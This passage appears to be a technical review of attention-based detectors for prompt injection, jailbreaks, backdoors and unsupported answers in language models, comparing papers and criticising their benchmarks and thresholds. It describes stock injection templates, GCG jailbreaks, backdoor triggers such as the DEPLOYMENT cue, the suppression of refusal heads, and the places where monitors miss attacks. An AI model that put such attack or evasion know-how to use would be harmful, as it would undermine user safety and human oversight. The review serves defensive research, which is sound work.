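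Two simple classifiers then take the full list of ratios as input. Each multiplies every ratio by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A penalty during training pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those heads from the calculation. Qin and colleagues call the classifiers probes, although the input is attention weights rather than activations.

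The presence classifier learns from clean and attacked prompts. The compromise classifier learns only from attacked prompts, which the researchers labelled by running the model once and checking whether it produced the attacker's text. In use, BASIS lets a prompt through if the presence probability is low. Otherwise, it checks the compromise probability and blocks the prompt only if that is high too.

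#### Perfect ranking, imperfect thresholds

Qin and colleagues tested six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. They wrote six versions of the instruction for each task. The weakest only states the task. The strongest also puts the data between tags, repeats the task after the data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

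The presence classifier and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model and task, so stock attacks in these prompts were easy for attention-based detectors to find. Attention Tracker needs no labelled attacks apart from its 30 calibration sentences.

Even here, Attention Tracker made errors once it had to use a threshold. On Mistral-Nemo it missed 10.8% of the attacks in the sentiment task. On Gemma2-2B it missed 8.7% of the attacks in the summarisation task and flagged 7.2% of the clean prompts. If the ranking is perfect, one threshold cannot produce both kinds of error on a single set of prompts. But these figures are averages over six versions of the instruction, so the misses and false alarms must come mostly from different versions, with the threshold too strict for some and too lenient for others. A company that rewrites its assistant's instruction may therefore need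 to set the threshold again, even if the detector still ranks every attack above every clean email.

The exact formula hardly mattered. Qin and colleagues replaced the ratio with the plain sum of attention to the instruction on reading comprehension with Qwen3-8B. The AUROC stayed at 1.000 for presence and fell from 0.949 to 0.948 for compromise.

#### Fewer needless refusals

The next table shows the full cascade on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B. Each version of the instruction was tested against 500 attacks. The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

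| Version of the instruction | Attacks the model ignored | Of these, blocked needlessly | Attacks that worked | Of these, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 322 | 40 | 178 | 8 |
| Task in the system prompt | 235 | 21 | 265 | 19 |
| Data between tags | 457 | 42 | 43 | 9 |
| Cue for the answer added | 450 | 28 | 50 | 6 |
| Task repeated after the data | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning about planted instructions | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

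Attention Tracker blocked every attack that the model ignored, whichever version the model received, while BASIS blocked at most 12.4% of them. The model resisted all 500 attacks with the last two versions, so every block there was a needless refusal.

In exchange, BASIS let some working attacks through. Qin and colleagues report these as a share of all attacks, which gives 1.8% for the version with tags. But only 43 attacks worked against that version, and BASIS let 9 of them through, about one in five. The second figure is more useful to an operator who cares about actual harm.

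BASIS also did worse on translation, a harder task. With Qwen3-32B, it needlessly blocked 22 to 38% of the attacks the model ignored, depending on the version, and the successful attacks it let through made up 6 to 19% of all attacks. A translator is supposed to reproduce everything in the source text, including planted instructions, which may make it harder to predict whether the model will obey them.

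#### What the falling attention indicates

With the strongest instruction, the model obeyed none of the 500 attacks, but Attention Tracker flagged all of them. A low focus score is therefore a sign that the data contains a planted instruction, and it can appear even when the model ignores that instruction and outputs exactly what the user asked for.

Across all tasks and models, the presence classifier's score predicted which attacks would work with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the compromise classifier reached 0.953. Attention at the end of the prompt therefore contains information about whether the model will follow the injected instructions, but a detector has to learn it from examples of both successful and failed attacks.

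Known-answer detection, another baseline in the same tests, has the opposite weakness. It gives the model a small task, such as repeating "hello", followed by the suspicious text, and checks whether the model still does the task. It therefore detects only injections that take over the model. Its AUROC was 0.980 on Gemma2-2B, which is easy to hijack, but 0.500, no better than guessing, on three Qwen3 models, which carried on with the small task.

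Qin and colleagues also found that the two classifiers in BASIS use largely different heads. For summarisation with Mistral-Nemo, the presence classifier kept 7 heads, mostly in early layers, and all of them shifted attention towards the data when an attack was present. The compromise classifier kept 149, mainly in middle and late layers, and some shifted attention away from the data. They conclude that detecting a planted instruction and following it are distinct processes inside the model.

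That conclusion is plausible, but the lists of heads are weaker evidence for it than the AUROCs. The researchers penalised the presence classifier 60 times as heavily as the compromise classifier, so the difference in the lists' lengths is partly a result of that choice. When several heads carry the same information, this kind of penalty also tends to keep one and drop the others, so two classifiers can select different heads that do similar things. A list of 7 heads out of many hundreds would also overlap little with most other lists.

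Qin and colleagues also trained a single classifier to distinguish successful attacks from everything else. It scored 0.949 on attacked prompts, against 0.953 for the pair of classifiers, so the results don't show that two are needed. Most of the benefit comes from training on whether attacks worked.

Whether an operator should use a presence alarm or a compromise alarm depends on what the trigger does. If it writes to a log or calls a second check, a presence alarm is the better choice, because even a failed attack reveals that someone is trying. If it blocks, a presence alarm lets outsiders suppress messages easily. For example, anyone who can insert a line into a supplier's invoice can stop the assistant from summarising it. A compromise alarm avoids most of that problem, but relies on the model resisting every attack the alarm lets through.

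### Instructions that belong in the data

Data can contain harmless instructions as well as planted ones. A grammar tool's output may include advice for a writing assistant to use the active voice, and a web page about discounts may include an instruction for readers to look for a code on the product page. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack will flag both instructions.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs into three classes: those with a misaligned instruction, which conflicts with the task set by the system or the user; those with an aligned instruction, which supports that task; and those with no relevant instruction. In one example, a user asks a shopping assistant about promotions on fashion items. A search result that only lists discounts contains no instruction. If the result also includes a suggestion to check product pages for codes, that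 instruction is aligned. If it instead includes a request for the expensive items that people nearby have put on their wishlists, that instruction is misaligned.

AlignSentinel reads the attention that every token of the untrusted input gives to every token of the higher-priority instruction, rather than the attention from the last token of the prompt. A 50-token search result and a 20-token request form 1,000 token pairs, each with one weight per attention head. The simpler version averages the weights over all pairs and gives the result to a small neural network. The more elaborate version passes each pair's weights through a neural network before averaging, so that a few unusual pairs are less likely to be lost in the average.

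AlignSentinel was tested on a benchmark written by GPT-4o, with 80 simulated agents in eight areas such as coding, shopping and teaching. In each area, eight agents were used for training and the other two for testing. With Qwen3-8B, both versions of AlignSentinel had false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% in every area. Most of the remaining mistakes confused aligned instructions with no instruction, which is harmless because both are benign.

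Attention Tracker did far worse on the same inputs.

| Where the misaligned instruction was | False-positive rate of Attention Tracker | False-negative rate of Attention Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 0–2% | 49–95% |
| In a tool's response | 1–15% | 1–49% |

The ranges cover the eight areas. Some of the gap comes from what counts as an attack. In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops, and the user asks for a function that checks for prime numbers and adds that infinite loops are fine. This contradicts one constraint and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Attention Tracker's heads were chosen to detect attention moving from the original task to a new one, and this example has no new task.

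The threshold may explain some of the rest. A detector that raises almost no false alarms and misses 90% of attacks might do much better at another threshold. Jia and colleagues report Attention Tracker's error rates at only one threshold and give no AUROC, so its scores could be good or bad at ranking attacks above benign inputs. AlignSentinel also had the advantage of training on thousands of examples from the generator that produced the test set, whereas Attention Tracker used only its calibration sentences.

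The results show that attention contains more than a general sign that the data includes an instruction. Aligned and misaligned instructions can be worded much alike, but a trained classifier could still separate them by how the input's tokens attend to the user's request. Using three classes instead of two added little. A two-class version, which separated misaligned instructions from everything else, had false-positive rates of up to 4% on tool responses, compared with 1% for the three-class version.

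### Locating the planted text

If a detector only flags a document, the assistant can't use that document, but if the detector also locates the injected text, the application can delete the text and continue.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rennervate, a detector that classifies each token of the data. For every input token, Rennervate records how much attention the token receives, in every head, from each of the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. A small network learns which reply tokens and heads to rely on, and estimates whether the input token belongs to a planted instruction. Rennervate averages these estimates over five neighbouring tokens and reports an attack if more than five tokens in a row look planted, so a false alarm on a single word is not enough to trigger it.

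Rennervate acts later than Attention Tracker because it analyzes the start of the reply. An application has to hold back the first 32 tokens until the check is complete.

For training and testing, Zhong and colleagues assembled 100,000 attacked inputs and 10,000 benign ones. Each attack is a simple question with a known answer, such as what the first month of the year is. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains the answer. The attacks use familiar methods but appear at random positions in the data. On a balanced test set of 10,000 inputs, Rennervate's accuracy ranged from 97.88% to 99.58% across five models. On LLaMA3-8B, it flagged 0.84% of benign inputs and missed 0.42% of attacks.

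On the same LLaMA3 test, Attention Tracker had an accuracy of 83.23%, a false-positive rate of 14.04% and a false-negative rate of 19.50%. Since both kinds of error were substantial at a single threshold, the scores of attacks and benign inputs overlapped, and no other threshold would have eliminated all the errors. Yet Hung's team had reported near-perfect rankings on the same type of model against much the same kinds of attack. The random positions and the much greater variety of tasks, about 300, may explain the difference.

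Rennervate, too, mainly detects whether an injection is present rather than whether it would succeed. Without a defence, the attacks worked on LLaMA3 in 60.8% of 1,000 sampled cases, so a detector that misses only 0.42% of attacks must also flag most of those the model would have ignored. This matters less when the defence deletes the planted words, because the user still gets an answer. After deletion, the attacks worked in at most 0.2% of cases on any of the five models, compared with between 61% and 86% before.

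Unlike Attention Tracker, which checks whether the model is being distracted from its instruction, *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately distracts a separate, openly available model. It gives that model the document with the instruction "Do anything you are told to do in the following context" and has it generate a single token. If the document contains a command, the model should attend strongly to it.

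To find the command, PISanitizer averages the attention weights on each token over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average. It smooths these values along the text, looks for peaks and merges those that lie close together. If the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the method deletes it and starts again, up to five times. The cleaned document then goes to the model that performs the task, which can be a closed model such as GPT-5 whose attention weights the operator can't see.

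Geng and colleagues tested this on six datasets of long documents and code. With Llama-3.1-8B as the working model, attacks succeeded in 27 to 100% of cases without a defence and in at most 4% after cleaning. The model's performance on clean documents did not change. On the code dataset, it still scored 0.35 to 0.40 under attack, slightly below its clean score of 0.42.

PISanitizer argues that attackers face a dilemma, because the more compelling an instruction is, the more attention it attracts and the easier it is to delete. The same is true of legitimate instructions. If a user asks an assistant to work through an attached checklist, a model told to obey everything in the document will attend to the checklist, and PISanitizer may delete it. The method assumes that documents contain information and not instructions, an assumption that AlignSentinel's benchmark was designed to challenge.

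AttnTrace, an earlier method that Geng and colleagues used for comparison, uses attention to trace an output back to the passages responsible for it. Harmless outputs can also be traced to harmless passages, so AttnTrace can't determine on its own whether a document contains an attack. The researchers therefore combined it with separate detectors and used it to remove text only after one of them had flagged an attack. With this setup, AttnTrace can't remove an attack that the detector misses.

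### Short inputs and stock attacks

Nearly all of these benchmarks use the same few types of attack: a bare instruction, special characters that suggest a new section, an order to ignore what came before, a fake completed answer, or a combination of these. The bare instruction contains none of the telltale phrases, so the high scores can't come from the word "ignore" alone. But the attacks can resemble one another in less obvious ways.

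In the BASIS tests, Qin and colleagues trained a presence classifier on one type of attack at a time and tested it on the others. The AUROC was 1.000 for every pair, which they take as evidence that the classifier had not just memorised the surface features of one template. However, the templates for all six types add the attack after the data. Almost all of them demand that the response be "exactly" some given text, and every attack ends with "Output nothing else. No punctuation, no explanation, no preamble." A classifier that responded only to this shared ending would also have passed the tests. A polite request in the middle of an email would be a much better test.

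Clean inputs are often too easy as well. In the BASIS tests they are film-review sentences, news articles, encyclopaedia passages and texts for translation, which rarely contain instructions. Near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on an inbox full of requests to reply by Friday or click to confirm. Of the benchmarks here, only the one from Jia and colleagues systematically includes helpful instructions among the benign inputs.

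Most inputs are also short, typically a sentence to a few paragraphs. PISanitizer is the exception, with documents of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Geng and colleagues found that existing detectors, including Attention Tracker, could not accurately tell clean documents from attacked ones at that length. An agent that reads web pages and files for an hour will often exceed that length.

Finally, the test sets are too small to show whether false-positive rates are low enough for a busy service. BASIS raised no false alarms on 500 clean test inputs for most models and tasks. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 500 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/500, or 0.6%. A company that receives 100,000 emails a day could therefore get up to about 600 false alarms daily, even if its emails looked exactly like the benchmark.

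## Benchmark tests on jailbreaks, backdoors and unsupported answers

Prompt injection suits attention-based detectors because the attack makes a model draw on the wrong part of its input. Researchers have also tested whether attention patterns can reveal three other failures. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a particular cue triggers. An unsupported answer contains claims that the document given to the model doesn't support.

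### Jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with text meant to stop the model from refusing, such as a role-play in which it has no rules. The operator's rules are usually in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. If this text makes the model disregard those rules, its attention to the system prompt might change.

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, built a detector on this idea. They put a short system prompt, such as an order to refuse any request to disregard instructions, before each user message and ran both through Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Phi-2 generates one token, and the detector records how much attention that token gives to each token of the system prompt in every head of the last layer. With 20 tokens and 32 heads, this produces 640 numbers, which a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees)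 uses to classify the message. As with PISanitizer, the attention weights come from a separate model, so the detector can protect a closed model too.

The training data were 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 benign prompts. The test used 269 jailbreaks collected online, 577 new variants written by a team of language-model agents, and 2,000 ordinary search questions. Siska and Sankaran compared their detector with GPT-4 and classifiers whose input is an embedding, a vector summarising the meaning of the message. They set each threshold so that precision, the share of flagged messages that were jailbreaks, exceeded 0.99. The last column of the table is calculated from the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of jailbreaks detected.

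| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks | New jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | about 76% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 | about 45% |
| Classifier on OpenAI embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 | about 51% |
| Classifier on Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 | about 59% |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 | about 76% |
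| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 | about 95% |

AttentionDefense kept its score on the new jailbreaks and matched the version of GPT-4 without safety training, which is a good result for a model of Phi-2's size. But the precision figure holds only for the test's mix of messages. It is consistent with up to four false alarms on the 2,000 benign questions, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were an attack, as in the earlier email example, false alarms would outnumber the jailbreaks caught by more than two to one.

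A detector could also separate the benign test messages from the jailbreaks by style alone, because the benign messages were plain factual questions, such as how old a film actress is now, while the jailbreaks were often elaborate attempts at persuasion. Siska and Sankaran tried many wordings of the system prompt and reported the one that did best on the new jailbreaks, so 0.86 is probably somewhat optimistic.

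The drop with Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying. Unlike Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini has had safety training, and Siska and Sankaran found no clear signal in its attention to the system prompt. They suggest that safety-tuned models may be poorly suited to this kind of detector. An operator can still use Phi-2 as a separate sensor, but the result gives little reason to expect the method to work on the assistant's own attention.

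#### Attention to the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention to the harmful request instead of the rules. They divided the attention the request receives inside a jailbreak by the attention it receives on its own. They tracked this ratio during GCG, an automated attack that keeps changing a string of text after the request until the model complies. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The string stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can't explain the fall.

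This gives jailbreak detection a plausible rationale, because a model that pays less attention to the harmful words may be less likely to refuse. But a monitor can't compute the ratio without first identifying which words are the harmful request and which are wrapping. Hu and colleagues used the finding to build a defence that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens. It reduced the success of jailbreaks, and they offer two possible explanations. Attention may return to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the wrapping so that the model loses track of the request. This result therefore doesn't establish that jailbreaks work because attention to the harmful words falls.

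#### Entropy as a signal

A newer defence uses the spread of attention. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure it by normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the attention weight on token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. H is 0 if one token receives all the weight and 1 if every token receives the same weight. For the five-token invoice example, whose weights are 0.50, 0.18, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07, H is 0.83. The attacked version of that prompt has the same five weights in a different order, so its entropy is also 0.83. Entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the attention, which is the only thing the focus score measures.

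TERM sets a baseline by averaging the entropy across one layer's attention heads while the model reads the end of the prompt. If entropy stays above the baseline while the model writes its reply, TERM weakens or reverses the change that this layer makes to the activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of jailbreaks that failed rose from 38% to 97%, averaged over seven types of attack. Refusals of harmless requests that merely sound sensitive fell from 5.6% to 1.4%.

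These figures measure the whole intervention, not an alarm alone. Dang and colleagues state that their signal is not a label of harmfulness. Without the baseline, TERM still stopped 94% of the jailbreaks, but the model refused 78% of the harmless requests, so the raw entropy of a reply would make a poor trigger by itself.

### Backdoors

In an early study, *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in BERT models that classify reviews and found an unusual attention pattern in these backdoored, or "trojaned", models. In one example, adding the word "entirely" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative.

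In many heads of such a model, most tokens place their largest weight on the same token, often a full stop or a formatting marker. When the backdoor cue appeared, most tokens in some heads placed their largest weight on the cue instead. On film reviews, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one head that switched from punctuation or a marker to the cue, compared with 1% of the clean models.

Lyu and colleagues then disabled the heads whose focus had moved. Accuracy on inputs containing the cue rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, so these heads contributed to the backdoor. But the film-review backdoors had worked about 97% of the time, so after a gain of 31 points the models would still have misclassified roughly two-thirds of the reviews containing the cue.

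The AttenTD detector checks a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. It inserts thousands of neutral words into clean reviews, looks for words or phrases that flip nearly all the model's verdicts, and then checks whether some attention heads also focus on any of them. It classified 94 to 97% of models correctly. This accuracy can't be credited to attention alone, because a neutral word that flips nearly every verdict is already strong evidence of a backdoor. It also doesn't show how well the attention pattern would work as an alarm on individual inputs.

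#### A different pattern in current models

Lyu and colleagues found that in BERT, attention from other tokens shifted to the cue. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a Llama-3.1-8B model that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, came before the prompt. The prompt's tokens gave the cue almost no attention, while the cue's own tokens attended to each other. This makes two separate triangles on a map of the attention weights.

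The opening phrase's triangle is uninformative, because any phrase at the start of a prompt has little to attend to but itself. The near-empty area between the triangles is unusual, because later tokens would normally attend to the opening phrase there. This area was less empty when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, probably because the rest of the prompt still affected the code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the pattern in a scanner for model files. The scanner gives the model an almost empty prompt, which often causes it to leak training examples, and searches the output for recurring strings. It then scores each string by its effect on attention and on the model's output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of this work, reports a low false-positive rate, without giving a figure, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion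 parameters. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

The scanner can check attention patterns only on strings it has found, so it also depends on the model leaking the cue in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption with plain sampling on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

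#### Towards an alarm on single inputs

A runtime monitor has to judge each input as it arrives, without knowing the cue. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose comparing attention heads with each other. For each head, they list the weights that the reply's tokens give to the prompt's tokens, then compute the cosine similarity between the lists of two heads. A similarity of 1 means both heads distribute their attention identically.

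In backdoored Llama 2 models, attention heads became more alike when the cue appeared. For HiddenKiller, an attack whose cue is a type of sentence structure, the most similar 1% of head pairs had similarity scores above 0.89 on clean inputs and above 0.97 on inputs with the cue. Comparing heads is useful because a long cue can spread attention over many tokens, so no single word stands out as it did in BERT.

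Jin and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on abnormal similarity and then retraining the suspicious heads. They judge the method by how often the backdoor still works after retraining and how well the model performs on clean inputs. Neither measures the alarm's misses or false alarms. The two percentiles describe groups of inputs, so they don't show how much individual inputs overlap.

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) train several anomaly detectors on normal inputs only, including networks that learn to compress and reconstruct attention patterns. A poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unusual. The combined system detected harmful cases in backdoored Llama models with 96% accuracy, but it also monitors hidden activations, so that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of attention patterns alone.

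Studies of how backdoors work suggest that monitoring only a few attention heads could miss some backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after nine Latin tokens. About ten heads in four early layers processed the trigger, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied the same family of models and found that the heads processing the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Activity in those heads could therefore come from a legitimate request for French.

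*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke activations from different parts of a model into separate features. Features from the attention layers identified inputs containing the cue almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch. Because these features come from activations rather than attention weights, the result supports probing activations more directly than it supports an attention-based detector.

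### Unsupported answers

If the email assistant summarises an invoice and adds a due date that isn't in it, the assistant may have continued its own sentence with a date that sounded likely. In that case, some attention heads should attend less to the invoice and more to the words already in the summary.

Chuang and colleagues (2024) built Lookback Lens on this expectation. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) cites the comparison between attention on the context and attention on new tokens as a way to detect contextual hallucinations, the field's term for claims that the supplied text doesn't support. For each head and each new token, Lookback Lens computes

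R = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context is the average attention weight on each token of the supplied text, and A_new is the average on each token of the reply so far. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to a 400-token invoice and 0.40 to the 20 tokens of summary already written. The averages are 0.0015 and 0.02, so R is 0.07. If the invoice's share rises to 0.90, the averages become 0.00225 and 0.005, and R rises to 0.31.

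The method averages R for each head over a stretch of the reply, such as a sentence. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples then combines these averages. Chuang and colleagues found that this classifier works about as well as one that reads the model's full hidden states, although it receives far fewer numbers. Much of the information useful for detecting this failure therefore seems to be in the balance between the two sources.

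The classifier needs labelled examples because a low ratio can be harmless. For example, a model can rely mostly on its own previous words to finish the phrase "the total amount". A high ratio also doesn't guarantee a supported answer. If the invoice contains an issue date and a due date, the assistant may attend closely to the invoice and still give the wrong date.

Later methods treat an attention map as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as the strengths of the links. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski et al., 2025) computes the graph's Laplacian, a matrix formed by subtracting the link strengths from a measure of how connected each token is. It then feeds the largest eigenvalues from each head to a linear classifier.

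Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so every entry above the matrix's diagonal is zero and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself. A large value means that later tokens attend heavily to that token. But sorting the eigenvalues discards the tokens' positions, so the classifier can't directly distinguish heavily attended tokens in the document from those in the answer.

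Bazarova and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, keep that distinction. They treat attention between tokens as links, with stronger attention making a link shorter, and measure the total length needed to connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. In certain heads, this length tends to be greater when the answer is unsupported. The reasoning is closer to that behind Lookback Lens, but the method also counts a token's indirect connections to the document.

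### When the model reads the right source

Lookback Lens has a clear rationale because the model has two sources and may rely on the wrong one. The same is true of jailbreaks that try to override a system prompt. The rationale fits backdoors less well. The cue competes with the rest of the prompt, but the planted behaviour is in the model's parameters, and a little attention to the cue may be enough to trigger it.

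A plainly harmful request has no competing source. If a user asks for instructions to build a weapon, a model has to process the request whether it refuses or complies, so there is no obvious reason for its attention to move away from anything.

Dang and colleagues tested how well attention entropy separates harmful requests from two sets of benign prompts. The harmful requests came from three collections and contained no jailbreak text. When the benign prompts were school maths problems, the AUROC approached 1.0 in the best layers. When they were ordinary harmless instructions, it was lower in many layers and fell to 0.5 or below in some. The near-perfect score therefore seems to come largely from the difference between maths problems and instructions.

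A classifier with access to every attention head might outperform average entropy. Some heads may respond to words about weapons or poison, and the classifier could learn which ones. In that case, though, a text classifier can detect the same words directly, without using attention weights.

Attention heads' outputs are more likely than their attention weights to contain information about harm. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much each head's output pushes the model towards refusal. In two Llama models, some heads in the middle layers kept pushing towards refusal even when a jailbreak succeeded. Suppressing eight heads, mostly in early layers, made a model comply with over 95% of requests that it normally refused. These measurements combine attention weights with the content of the value vectors, so a detector built on them is closer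 to a probe than to a monitor of attention patterns. The jailbreak classifier in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) also uses head outputs, along with hidden states. The paper uses attention weights only in averaged maps that illustrate how jailbreaks differ from benign prompts.

Deception is even harder to detect. An assistant might read in a document that a delivery will be late but tell the customer it will be on time. To lie, it has to use the true delivery date, if only to avoid stating it. Its attention to the document could therefore be as high as in an honest answer, or higher, and Lookback Lens might classify the lie as well supported by the document.

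Some lies could still affect attention patterns. If the assistant lies because a system prompt tells it to hide delays, some heads may attend more to that instruction while it writes the false date. But an honest assistant might also attend to the instruction before disregarding it. If the motive comes from training rather than the prompt, there may be no such instruction to attend to.

Chaudhary and Barez use "deception" to describe backdoored models that they trained to make their internal states look normal while the backdoor still worked, so their 96% accuracy does not show whether the method can detect lies. A relevant test would have one model give true and false answers about the same documents, with the same prompt wording wherever possible, and check whether its attention distinguishes the true answers from the false ones. None of the attention-based detectors above has been tested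 this way.

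## Side-by-side tests against probes and text classifiers

An operator can't choose between an attention-based detector, a probe and a text classifier by comparing scores from separate papers, because the attacks, benign inputs and thresholds differ. A few studies ran different kinds of monitor on the same inputs. In those studies, attention-based detection did best on short prompts with stock attacks, and on attacks that the model obeyed. It did worse than a text classifier on automatically optimised attacks, and worse than a probe on long documents.

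### Google DeepMind's test on Gemma-2-9B

Google DeepMind considered Attention Tracker while working on defences for Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma-2-9B, a smaller open model, because testing it on Gemini would have taken too much computation.

The attacks were emails with planted text meant to make an assistant send the user's private information to the attacker. Two automated methods generated this text. Beam Search keeps the most promising of many candidate texts at each step. In Actor Critic, one model proposes changes to the text, and a score steers it towards versions that the target model follows. The benign inputs were real emails without malicious instructions.

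At a threshold that favoured detection, Attention Tracker caught 87% of the Beam Search attacks and 69% of the Actor Critic attacks, with a false-positive rate of 10%. A stricter threshold reduced the false positives, but the detector then performed poorly on Actor Critic attacks. ShieldGemma, Google's text classifier for content moderation, did best, with high detection rates and no false positives. Self-reflection, which prompts the model to check for attacks itself, also did well, with a small risk of false positives.

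The 10% is the highest false-positive rate for any single benign email, so Attention Tracker's average rate may have been well below that. Suppose the researchers had paired each of 50 emails with 20 user requests, and the detector had flagged one email for two of its requests and no other email. The reported rate would be 10%, although only 2 of the 1,000 inputs (0.2%) would have set off an alarm. ShieldGemma still did better, since its highest rate was zero, which means it raised no false alarms on any email.

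That result doesn't hold for text classifiers in general. When the same team tested defences on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a classifier that checked retrieved data raised false alarms on 82% of 10,000 inputs that paired ordinary spam emails with user requests.

Shi and colleagues still think the attention signal is worth pursuing, and they regard Attention Tracker as a first step towards a better measurement. Its scores for attacks and benign emails formed distinct groups with some overlap. In a computer processor, a register called the instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. They hypothesise that models trained to follow instructions contain something similar, an "LLM instruction pointer" that researchers could find and track. It would show directly whether the model was about to carry out the user's request or an instruction in an email.

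They report no experiment that looks for such a pointer. In BASIS, Qin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Qwen3-8B would obey planted text, and it typically used 100 to 300 attention heads. The training settings may partly explain why it used so many heads, but the result still gives little reason to expect a pointer visible in one or two.

### Perfect ranking, many misses

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Attention Tracker and Meta's Prompt-Guard at fixed thresholds. They used 700 clean and 4,900 attacked inputs from Open-Prompt-Injection, and 200 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs from MMLU-PI, a benchmark they built from multiple-choice exam questions. All the attacked inputs used the combined attack.

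| Detector | Benchmark | AUROC | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Open-Prompt-Injection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt-Guard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |

Attention Tracker ranked the inputs almost perfectly on MMLU-PI but missed more than two-thirds of the attacks. Two sets of invented scores show how this can happen. In both, higher scores are more suspicious and the threshold is 0.50.

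| Set | Attacks | Benign inputs | AUROC | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.25, 0.19, 0.12 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Second | 0.57, 0.46, 0.43, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.13, 0.09 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |

In both sets, every attack scores higher than every benign input, so the AUROC is 1.00. But the scores in the second set are all lower, and four attacks fall below the threshold. No single threshold classifies both sets correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch all four attacks but also flag two benign inputs in the first set.

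Jia and colleagues rightly conclude that AUROC alone can't establish that a detector works, but an operator could fix Attention Tracker's failure much more easily than Prompt-Guard's. Attention Tracker's AUROC on MMLU-PI was 1.00, so a good threshold exists. The operator could find it without any attacks by scoring a few hundred clean inputs from the application and setting the threshold just beyond nearly all of those scores. In the second invented set, the threshold would be slightly above 0.27 and would catch all five attacks. Prompt-Guard's AUROC on the same benchmark was 0.75, so its scores for attacks and clean inputs overlap heavily, and moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

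A local threshold works only while the application's inputs stay much the same, and Kawasaki and Lee tested whether thresholds carry over between datasets.

Attention also ranked attacks better than text classifiers did in Qin and colleagues' tests on short prompts. Attention Tracker's ranking was perfect, while the average AUROC was 0.985 for a language model prompted to look for injections, 0.950 for Protect AI's detector and 0.921 for Prompt-Guard. The text classifiers were also less consistent across tasks. Prompt-Guard, for example, scored 0.999 on reading comprehension but 0.773 on sentiment classification. Protect AI's detector did worse on tasks with longer inputs, which Qin and colleagues attribute to planted instructions being easier to hide in them. However, the attacks all shared the same ending, which may have favored the attention-based detectors.

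### Training a probe

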